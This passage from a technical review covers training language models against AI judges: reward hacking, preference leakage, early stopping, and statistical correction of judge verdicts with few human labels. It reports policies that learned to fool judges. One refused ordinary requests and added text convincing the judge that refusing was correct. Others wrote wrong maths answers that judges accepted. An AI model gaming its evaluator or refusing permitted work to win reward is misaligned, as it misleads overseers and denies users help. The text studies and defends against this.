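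Wolf and colleagues treated the stand-in labeller's preferences as the truth. A real judge has biases that recur in every round, so relabelling keeps the reward model close to the judge without bringing the judge's preferences any closer to people's.

### Scoring every answer

Direct scoring needs no stored labels. Lee and colleagues took the judge's average score for each new answer on a scale of 1 to 10, weighting each score by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the average to between −1 and 1. An average of 7.5 becomes a reward of about 0.44.

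One experiment compared direct scoring by a judge with a reward model trained on preferences from a judge of the same size. People preferred the summaries from direct scoring in 60 per cent of comparisons. The gain may have come from avoiding an out-of-date reward model or from avoiding the errors a reward model makes when it imitates a judge, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

However, scoring new answers during training doesn't make the judge's errors harder to exploit. The judge itself now scores thousands of the policy's answers, and training reinforces those that score highly, even when the scores are wrong.

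The cost of judge calls depends on the size of the run. A small experiment described below used 64 answers per step for 150 steps, or 9,600 judge calls, which would cost about $100 at a cent each. A large run with at least 1,024 answers per step for 1,200 steps would cost more than $12,000 at the same price.

Pairwise comparison works well for stored labels but poorly for training a policy against the judge, because the policy usually writes several answers to each prompt and comparing them all takes many judge calls. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that, in mathematics, the policy also learned to exploit pairwise judging faster.

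### Do reasoning judges hold up better?

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the "gold-standard" judge to score answers from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its scores. They trained the non-reasoning judges to output only the score. They first trained the reasoning judges to reproduce the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

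Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The researchers scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts, using both the judge used in training and the gold-standard judge.

| Judge used in training | Score from that judge | Score from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 1.7B | Rises to near the maximum | Falls to a very low level |
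| Non-reasoning, 4B to 14B | Rises to near the maximum | Peaks, then falls; larger judges generally give a later and higher peak |
| Reasoning, 1.7B | Rises to near the maximum | Reaches a higher peak than with the non-reasoning 1.7B judge, then declines less severely |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B | Rises to near the maximum | Rises slowly, then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps |

With the non-reasoning judges, the gap between the two scores widened during training. Making these judges larger only delayed the fall. The 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem, because both scores kept rising.

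The researchers read 100 answers from one of the highest-scoring policies and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests and added text designed to convince the judge that refusing was correct. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but it still gave such answers high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

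A judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge did not predict whether training against it would produce the familiar fall. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge 85.9, yet of these two only the 14B judge produced the fall. A 4B reasoning judge that had never been trained to copy the gold-standard judge's reasoning scored 85.1 and also produced it. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold-standard judge picks up its blind spots too, so a policy that learns to fool the trained judge also fools the gold-standard one.

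The gold-standard judge gave higher scores to policies trained with judges that wrote about 980 tokens before each verdict than to policies trained with judges that wrote about 43. But these scores are weak evidence of better quality, given what the highest-scoring answers looked like. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Training each policy took 32 data-centre graphics cards, plus another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

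A small team would more likely use a judge model without modifying it. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. The policies soon received higher scores from this judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge improved little.

### Tests with known answers

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so there is no question of whom to trust. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics. The judge saw each solution without the correct answer and judged whether the final answer was right. The table shows the change over 150 training steps, measured on 200 new problems.

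| Policy | Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The Llama judge was fooled even though it was 16 times the size of the policy. Many of the wrong answers that it and the other judges accepted probably looked like honest mistakes. For example, the 7B judge passed an answer in which every step was correct except the last sum. The 1.5B policy could have learned more, since rewarding it for correct answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points. The 0.5B policy made no clear gain even when it was rewarded for correct answers.

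Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy. Choosing a good judge still matters. All of these judges were small and answered only yes or no, so a current top model should do considerably better.

Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern with far more capable models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on harder mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73 per cent, then fell while the reward kept rising. A team with a strong judge and an 8-billion-parameter policy faces less risk of this, but Wang's results suggest that a larger judge isn't enough by itself to prevent it.

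### When to stop

#### A larger beta

For DPO, raising beta is the easiest protection. Rafailov and colleagues found that policies trained with a low beta peaked early in training, which is good evidence that raising it helps. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares beta values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, a reasonable range to try.

The number of labels also limits how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure the distance by the KL divergence K, which is the average of log(policy(y) / start(y)) over the policy's own answers. In their model, the possible gain in quality from M comparisons is at most roughly

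gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

where s is the spread in quality among answers and p is the share of labelled answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(p × M), moving further adds risk and no benefit. If p were 1, the limit would be 5.7 for 300 comparisons and 9.2 for 10,000. A K of 5.7 is about what a team would get by always choosing the best of 800 sampled answers.

So 33 times as many labels justify only 1.6 times as much movement, with about 27 per cent more gain. The predicted growth in gain matched the results well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but these experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and their labels came from the same model that defined quality. If the judge is biased, more labels raise this limit on movement but don't make it any safer to approach.

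The case for a larger beta is weaker in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tried betas from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B non-reasoning judge, and every policy still over-optimised. In a small experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a beta of 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent because it pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got better results by penalising large training gradients. The penalty steers the policy away from answers whose reward depends on a narrow quirk. It also stopped a policy from exploiting a judge in mathematics, but that judge could see the correct answers, so a team without them may not get the same protection.

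#### Early stopping

The team can't use the judge's score to decide when to stop training, because the score keeps rising after answer quality peaks. Rerunning the judge on old human-labeled pairs doesn't help either, because an unchanged judge will agree with people exactly as often as before. The team has to check new answers from the policy.

A team can save a copy of the policy after each quarter of the run, then have people compare each copy's answers with the starting model's on the prompts in the gold set. With 100 comparisons per copy, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the comparisons will reveal a collapse in quality but not a slight decline. At three minutes per comparison, four copies would take 20 hours. Where the prompts have known answers, a program can check the policy's answers every few steps at almost no expense.

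Checks should begin early in reinforcement learning. In Wang's runs, after only 13 to 49 steps, judges were typically accepting 30 per cent of the kind of wrong answers they had rejected at first. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers some direct evidence for stopping early. A policy whose training stopped when an automatic detector found signs of reward hacking beat one trained with a KL penalty, although GPT-4 did the grading.

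#### A second judge

A second judge from another model family can score saved copies of the policy without taking part in training. If the training judge's score rises while the second judge's falls, the team should stop training. In Liu and colleagues' study, this rule would have caught the failures with non-reasoning judges but missed those with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges. Someone should therefore also read a few answers from every copy, since reading five would have exposed the trick in the policy Liu and colleagues inspected.

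A second judge can also change the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the second judge subtracted points for bad habits that the system identified during training. This allowed longer training and produced better answers in counselling and creative writing, whereas retraining the reward model on the same habits didn't prevent reward hacking. The method adds a judge call for every answer and can only penalize a habit after it has appeared.

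Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to play a critic, which argued to the judge that each solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose by about 2 points, and accuracy then held steady. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge unless the researchers limited the length of its arguments, and ready-made critics that weren't trained alongside the policy didn't help. Training a critic this way is probably too much work for a small team.

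#### Fewer rounds

Wolf and colleagues' results suggest planning for two or three rounds of relabelling. Another is worth running only if people prefer the newest policy to the previous one, since each round requires more labels and training time.

#### Length and truncated answers

Length is easy to monitor, and monitoring it would have revealed the shrinking essays in Qian's experiment. The team should also count truncated answers, which are cut off at the maximum length. One of Wang's judges accepted 97 per cent of truncated wrong answers, so the policy could earn a reward without finishing. Giving truncated answers the lowest score removes that incentive.

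But a normal answer length is weak evidence that the judge hasn't been fooled. With the same judge, the wrong answers that fooled it averaged 186 tokens, and the other answers averaged 183. The length of the judge's explanations may also be worth measuring. In Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, the explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the judge's checks became more superficial.

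## Testing the trained model without relying on the same judge

A team that lacks human labels for training usually lacks them for testing too. Comparing the trained policy with the starting model is circular if the team uses the same judge that labelled the training pairs. Training made the policy more likely to write what this judge prefers, so its win rate with this judge should rise whether or not the judge's preferences are sound. The training judges' scores rose in this way in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

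Testing with a different judge takes almost no extra effort and removes part of the problem. It removes less when the two judges are closely related.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that tests a policy is related to the model that supplied its training data. They call the resulting inflation of scores preference leakage, and they describe three ways in which the two models can be related:

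- They are the same model.
- One derives from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its answers.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model to imitate each set of answers, first using Mistral 7B and then Qwen 2.5 14B. The same three large models then judged these "students" by comparing their answers in pairs on two sets of chat questions.

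Both judges in a contest see the same answers, so any difference between their verdicts must come from the judges. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from the two judges, as a percentage of that average, and then averages the result over both students. If the two students are equally good, a score of 23.6 per cent means that each judge gives its own student about 62 per cent of the wins, while the other judge gives that student about 38 per cent.

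| Relation between data supplier and test judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Supplier trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Supplier trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

These figures are for Mistral students in the comparison between GPT and Gemini. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, leakage was close to zero for both kinds of student. This result does not rule out leakage, because the score only detects differences between two judges, and a preference that both judges share would cancel out.

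The DPO experiment is closer to what a team with a judge would do. Li and colleagues first trained a student on human-written answers, then had each judge label pairs and trained on those labels. The leakage score was 5.2 per cent. In an otherwise even contest, that means a student would win roughly 53 per cent of comparisons under the related judge and 47 per cent under the other. Preference labels therefore seem to cause much less leakage than copied answers, but a six-point gap can still be as large as the improvement a team hopes to find. A policy trained first on the judge's answers and then on its labels would presumably show more leakage.

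Preference leakage differs from self-preference in that the judge did not write the answers it favours. The judges identified their own students' answers with accuracy around or below chance. A small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82 per cent of the time, so the answers carried traces of the students' teachers. Style accounted for much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

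A test judge can favour a policy even when no training data links the two. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from every family tested favoured models from their own family, though no judge saw its own answers. Controlling for how predictable each judge found the text reduced this effect by 61 per cent. The safest test judge therefore belongs to neither the training judge's family nor the policy's. Even then, the separation is incomplete. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses separate judges for training and testing, but acknowledges that this does not separate the text on which the judges were originally trained.

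Training hard against one judge can also produce mistakes that unrelated judges accept. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about school mathematics and made them answer without reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20 per cent. The share of its own answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed flat. A Gemma judge not used in training accepted 76 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 92 per cent afterwards. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, 55 per cent of the wrong answers passed.

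This test was deliberately harsh, and the gap between the judge's verdict and the truth was far smaller when the models could reason. But the test shows that a panel of judges can't replace an outside check. For questions with one right answer, making the judge commit to its own solution first cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72 to 1 per cent. This method doesn't work for open-ended tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, so those still need people to check them.

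### Correcting many verdicts with a few human labels

People don't have to label the whole test. If they label a random part of it, the team can measure the judge's errors there and correct its verdicts on the rest. Two rates describe those errors when a judge compares the trained policy with the starting model:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the policy's real wins, according to people, that the judge also counts as wins.
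- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the policy's real losses that the judge counts as wins.

The judge's observed win rate mixes the two:

observed share = true share × TPR + (1 − true share) × FPR

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge picks the policy's output in 60 per cent of comparisons, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.85 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.25. The policy's true win rate is then (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.583. The correction is small in this case, at 1.7 points, but it grows as the true win rate moves away from 62.5 per cent, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel. A policy that had not improved, with a true win rate of 50 per cent, would win 55 per cent of comparisons under this judge.

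Statisticians have used this formula since 1978 to correct medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in both rates. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/w + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/l] / (TPR − FPR)²

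where p is the observed share from n judge verdicts, t is the corrected share, and w and l are the numbers of wins and losses among the human labels. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels, and the division by (TPR − FPR)² magnifies everything.

Suppose people label 300 comparisons and prefer the policy in 175 of them, and the judge labels 2,000 others.

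| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw share | 60.0% | 2.1 points, around the wrong figure |
| Corrected, if both rates were known exactly | 58.3% | 3.6 points |
| Corrected, rates estimated from the 300 labels | 58.3% | 8.2 points |
| The 300 human labels alone | 58.3% | 5.6 points |

The correction is less precise than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels to measure the judge's errors but discards the direct result that people preferred the policy 175 times out of 300.

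Prediction-powered inference keeps that information. It starts from the human result and uses the judge to check whether the labelled sample was unusually kind to the policy:

estimate = human share + weight × (judge's share on unlabelled comparisons − judge's share on labelled ones)

If the judge prefers the policy in 62 per cent of the 300 labelled comparisons but only 60 per cent of the other 2,000, the labelled sample was probably a little favourable to the policy. Multiplying that 2-point difference by about 0.53, the best weight for this judge, lowers the estimated win rate from 58.3 to 57.3 per cent. The margin of error is 4.6 points, about the same as with 440 human labels and no judge. PPI++, a version of this method, chooses the weight from the data, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

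*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the basic version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than the plain correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. The paper also tests the methods on Chatbot Arena votes from three contests between Claude Opus 4 and another model, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The plain correction gave 90 per cent intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless, while PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

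However, each contest had only 41 to 49 labelled comparisons, and those labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide by the ordinary formula, so the judges seem to have added nothing. One reason is that they were weak. On the contest with Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2 had an estimated TPR of 0.64 and an FPR of 0.50, which is close to guessing.

### The factor-of-two limit

There is a ceiling on what any such method can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, consider tests where each answer either passes or fails. Let b be the tested model's true score, meaning the share of its answers that pass, and let a be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is right. Their theorem holds that if

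0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is at most 0.5. They also prove that the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − correlation²)

which is then at most 2. So when the judge is no more accurate than the model it tests, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. The proof covers unbiased methods that label a random sample and use only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts.

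To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. At best, the judge's 100 mistakes are all good answers flagged as wrong. It then catches all 100 wrong answers, but only half of the 200 answers it flags are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the correct ones is 0.44, so each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 good ones, it is still 90 per cent accurate, but each human label counts as only 1.25.

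High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 900 times, but its verdicts would provide no information about which answers were good.

A judge stronger than the policy can exceed the limit of 2 because it makes fewer mistakes. If it makes a quarter as many as the policy, the limit rises to 8. In the example, a judge that caught all 100 wrong answers and flagged only 25 good ones would make each human label count as 4.5 labels. A team that tests an 8-billion-parameter policy with a much larger model is in this position, so the theorem is less discouraging for that team than for a laboratory testing its newest model.

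In practice, gains above a factor of two were rare. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Dorner and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts produced such gains only when top models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped a little. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was 5 per cent less accurate.

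For win rates, however, the theorem's condition usually fails, because b is the policy's win rate, often between 50 and 60 per cent, and a decent judge agrees with people more often than that. The general ceiling still applies, and it is low for ordinary judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with human votes on 39,716 pairs and found 68 per cent agreement. If such a judge errs equally in both directions and the contest is close, 300 human labels combined with the judge's labels are worth about 350 human labels alone.

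To double the value of the human labels in a close contest, a judge must agree with people about 85 per cent of the time. If two people agree on 75 per cent of pairs, even a perfect judge would only just reach that level under the simple model of human disagreement used earlier for choosing a judge. For matters of taste, noise in the human votes may therefore limit the savings more than the judge's weaknesses do. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with expert votes, GPT-4 less than doubled the value of the labels for every model that Dorner and colleagues tested.

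### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

The plain correction starts to beat human labels alone at the same 85 per cent, assuming unlimited judge verdicts, equal error rates in both directions and a win rate of 50 per cent. At other win rates, the judge has to be better. Lee, Zeng and colleagues checked seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena contests between Alpaca 13B, an old open model, and other models. None was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

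*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for safety checks, which test whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per cent and the true failure rate is 15 per cent. By the paper's formula, using a judge that catches 90 per cent of failures makes the test more powerful than using human labels alone if the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers, but not if it flags 10 per cent. False alarms matter so much because most of the answers are good.

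Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered methods usually outperformed their own method, especially with poor judges. For a small team, PPI++ is probably the sensible default. With a well-chosen weight, it should do no worse than human labels alone in a reasonably large sample. The judge's two error rates are still worth reporting because they show what kind of mistake it makes.

### Old error rates don't carry over

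The plain correction's one real advantage, shown by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, is that it stays unbiased when the true share changes between the labelled set and the test, whereas prediction-powered inference does not. A team could therefore, in principle, measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new policy.

Correcting a judge's verdicts with one set of error rates only works if the judge errs at the same rates on every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this failed. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much better at spotting Qwen's mistakes than Gemma's. PPI++,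 with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

Training against a judge makes this problem worse, because it changes the judge's error rates on the policy's answers. In Zhou's experiment, correcting the final pass rate with the error rates from before training would have given an accuracy of around 90 per cent, when the true figure was 20 per cent. People therefore have to label answers from the trained policy for the test.

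### A test plan for 300 human comparisons

The plan below needs 300 new comparisons, or about 15 hours of work, on top of the team's original 300. The team can reuse the old prompts if it kept them out of training.

1. Before training, set aside about 2,300 prompts that resemble real use. Choose 300 of them at random for people to judge. Picking the hardest or most disputed ones would undermine the correction, since most methods assume that the choice doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods that relax this, but a random sample is much simpler.

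2. Write down what will count as success, including limits on answer length and a rule for ties. In a small blind test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four model judges gave the trained policy 63 per cent wins and the human majority gave it 51, mostly because people declared more ties. Counting each tie as half a win shrinks that gap from 12 points to 4.

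3. Have the trained policy and the starting model answer every prompt. Hide which model wrote which answer and shuffle the order.

4. Have people judge the first 100 of their comparisons. If the policy wins fewer than 40, stop and fix the training, which leaves 200 comparisons for the next attempt. Don't stop early for a good result, because early leads are often luck.

5. Run a test judge from another family on all 2,300 comparisons, in both orders. This takes 4,600 calls, or about $46 at a cent each. Choose this judge with the older gold set and not with the new labels, which would flatter it. Where a program can check the answers, use the program instead.

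6. Calculate the human win rate first, then the PPI++ estimate, and report both with their margins. Report the judge's raw win rate, TPR and FPR next to them.

The table shows the win rate that the policy would need for the result to be clearly above 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Win rate needed |
|---|---|
| 300 human labels | 55.7% |
| The same, plus a judge with 68% agreement | 55.3% |
| The same, plus the judge in the worked example (81% agreement) | 54.7% |

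With human labels alone, a policy whose true win rate is 58 per cent would pass about four times in five. One at 53 per cent would usually fail, because this budget is too small to detect such a small difference reliably. If a difference that small matters, the team needs more human labellers.

If the judge's comparisons show a clear win and the human comparisons don't, the team should go by the human result. It should then read the comparisons where the judge preferred the policy and people preferred the starting model, because these are the best place to look for whatever the policy has learned to exploit. The worked example would have about 31 of them, few enough to read in an afternoon.

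## When judge labels beat a small human dataset

For ordinary writing tasks, thousands of cheap judge labels will usually train a better model than 300 human labels. Human labels are better when the judge's preferences differ greatly from the users' and a few hundred comparisons are enough to show the difference. Both conditions matter because a task the judge evaluates poorly may also be too complicated to learn from 300 comparisons.

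### Bias against sample size

Suppose a team only wants to know how often its users prefer an answer with bullet points to the same answer in plain paragraphs. If it asks n randomly chosen users, the result will be right on average but off by chance in any one sample. If the true share is p, the average squared error is

p × (1 − p) / n

A judge has the opposite problem. The team can buy so many judge labels that chance hardly matters, but the result stays off by a fixed bias b, so the squared error is b². People therefore give the better estimate once

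n > p × (1 − p) / b²

When users are evenly split, p × (1 − p) is 0.25 and the crossover comes at 0.25 / b².

| Judge's bias | Human labels needed to match the judge |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 2 points | 625 |
| 1 point | 2,500 |

With 300 human labels, the typical error is 2.9 points, so they are a better choice than a judge that is 5 points off, but a worse one than a judge that is only 2 points off. On this question, a judge with a 5-point bias is about as accurate as 100 human labels, whether it labels ten thousand pairs or a million. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) describes the same trade-off for win rates.

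Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, develop the idea for simulated surveys. In their example, 40 per cent of students can solve a test question, but a model simulating students solves it 60 per cent of the time. The margin of error is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated students, and so narrow that it excludes the true figure with 18 or more. Their method uses questions with known human answers to find how many simulated responses a team can use before the margins miss too many of those answers. They call this number the model's effective human sample size.

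A small sample of people can estimate average survey answers better than a language model. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, had six language models answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey in the role of people from Argentina, China, the UK and the US. The average of two randomly chosen respondents was closer to the true average than the models' answers in 60.8 per cent of cases. This rose to over 86 per cent with 16 respondents and 97.6 per cent with 128.

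In the bullet-point example, 16 people would beat the judge that often if its bias were about 18 points, which is very large. Answering a survey as a stranger would is also a different task from choosing the better of two answers, so the result illustrates the crossover but can't be used to estimate where it falls for preference labels.

The calculation also assumes that the labellers are the people whose preferences matter. Crowdworkers who stand in for experts have their own bias, which can be larger than a judge's. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and judge ratings of summaries with expert ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On factual consistency, the crowd's median rating scored −0.35 and the judge Gemma 3 scored 0.65. Both judges in the study also beat the crowd on coherence and relevance.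 On fluency, however, the judges and the crowd all agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

### Why a reward model needs far more labels

A reward model has to learn how users weigh length, tone, accuracy and other qualities, and how those weights change with the type of request. Even a simple preference, such as whether to use bullet points, might differ between recipes, legal letters and messages of condolence.

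Suppose requests fall into 40 kinds, and each kind has its own share to estimate. Splitting 300 human labels among them leaves 7 or 8 per kind, which raises the typical error from 2.9 points for a single overall share to 18 points for each kind. If the judge is off by 5 points on every kind, matching it would take 100 human labels per kind, or 4,000 in total.

The figure of 40 is only an illustration. A reward model starts from a language model already trained on many recipes and letters, so what it learns from one kind of request can apply to another, and it may need fewer labels for each kind. But it has far more than 40 things to learn.

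A judge's bias is rarely the same for every kind of request. Suppose a judge is off by 20 points on one kind and by 2 points on each of 39 others. Replacing it on all 40 would take about 7,200 human labels, because the labels would also have to match its accuracy on the 39 kinds it judges well. Matching it on the one bad kind would take only 6 or 7. A human dataset that is much too small to train on can therefore still be large enough to correct the judge on a few kinds of request.

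A similar crossover appears in text classification. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on human-labelled examples with models fine-tuned on examples generated by a language model. The two did equally well up to about 100 examples. Beyond that, performance kept improving with more human examples but levelled off with synthetic ones. By 400 examples, the models trained on human data led by up to 5 per cent in widely used languages and up to 10 per cent in less common ones. Ranking open-ended answers involves many more distinctions than sorting texts into a few categories, so its crossover should come later.

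### The same money spent on people or on a judge

Banerjee and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a fixed budget buys. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained each model to copy the chosen answers, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO. At their prices, the same budget bought very different amounts of human-labeled and judge-labeled data.

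| Budget | Human pairs | Judged helpfulness pairs | Judged summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,150 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

A judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The researchers ran every setting twice with different random samples, and the curves had the same shape both times.

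On helpfulness, most of the improvement from judged data came within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, and Olmo got worse. Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. The best human source, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, barely changed any model's helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it beat the best result from judged data for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

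On summaries, models trained on human data never did as well as those trained on judge-labelled data. Llama's best win rate was 72 per cent with judge-labelled data and 59 per cent with 10,000 human pairs. Qwen's results are the most relevant to a team with 300 comparisons, because Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training.

| Human pairs used to train Qwen | Win rate on summaries |
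|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 76 | 33% |
| 307 | 21% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

Training on 307 human pairs roughly halved the win rate, and Qwen needed about 6,000 pairs to return to its starting win rate. One suggested explanation is that a small dataset damages a skill the model already has, and improving that skill takes more data. The same could happen to a policy that already writes decent answers.

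Splitting the money between human and judge labels didn't help either. With $13,000 to spend, the researchers put 95 to 99 per cent into human data, but judged pairs are so cheap that they still outnumbered human pairs in most of the mixtures. On summaries, Llama's mixtures scored 52 to 56 per cent, worse than either source alone. In nearly every other case, the mixture did worse than the better single source. These mixtures simply pooled the data, so they don't test whether it would help to aim human labels at the judge's weak points.

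The choice of human data also mattered. One dataset inferred preferences from Reddit scores, counting a comment as preferred if it outscored an earlier one. Training on it made all three models worse at helpful conversation, even when the researchers filtered it by topic and score. Reddit users upvote jokes and well-timed comments as well as helpful ones, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. HelpSteer3, in contrast, came from annotators with explicit guidelines. A team that plans to add public human data to its own 300 pairs should check how people produced the labels.

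### More than the labels changed

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the prompts and answers also differed. An 8-billion-parameter chat model wrote all the text in the judged datasets, while the human-labeled summary pairs came from a dataset published in 2020 that used older models' summaries. Every model was first trained to imitate the chosen answers, so those trained on the judged datasets also learned to write like a more modern model.

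The summary results suggest that this mattered. Most of the gain from judged data came with the first $100, or about 5,150 pairs, yet even 10,000 human pairs fell short of the judged data's best result. The number of labels is therefore unlikely to fully explain the judged data's advantage. Price doesn't explain it either, since the overall pattern held when the cost of a human pair varied from $1.00 to $1.60.

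These were base models with no training as assistants, and two of them could hardly summarise. Much of their early improvement probably came from learning to answer in the right form. A team whose policy already follows instructions has less of that improvement to gain.

The test may have favoured judged data on summaries. The test judge was told to value brevity and clean formatting over coverage, and models trained on judged data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for models trained on human data. On the 50 comparisons per task that two of the researchers also labelled, the test judge agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 78 and 66 per cent for summaries, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. The test judge came from a different model family than the labelling judge, so preference leakage is less of a concern.

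The study is good evidence that a budget of a few hundred dollars should go first to data labeled by a judge model, but much weaker evidence that the judge's labels are better than people's.

### The same answers with different labels

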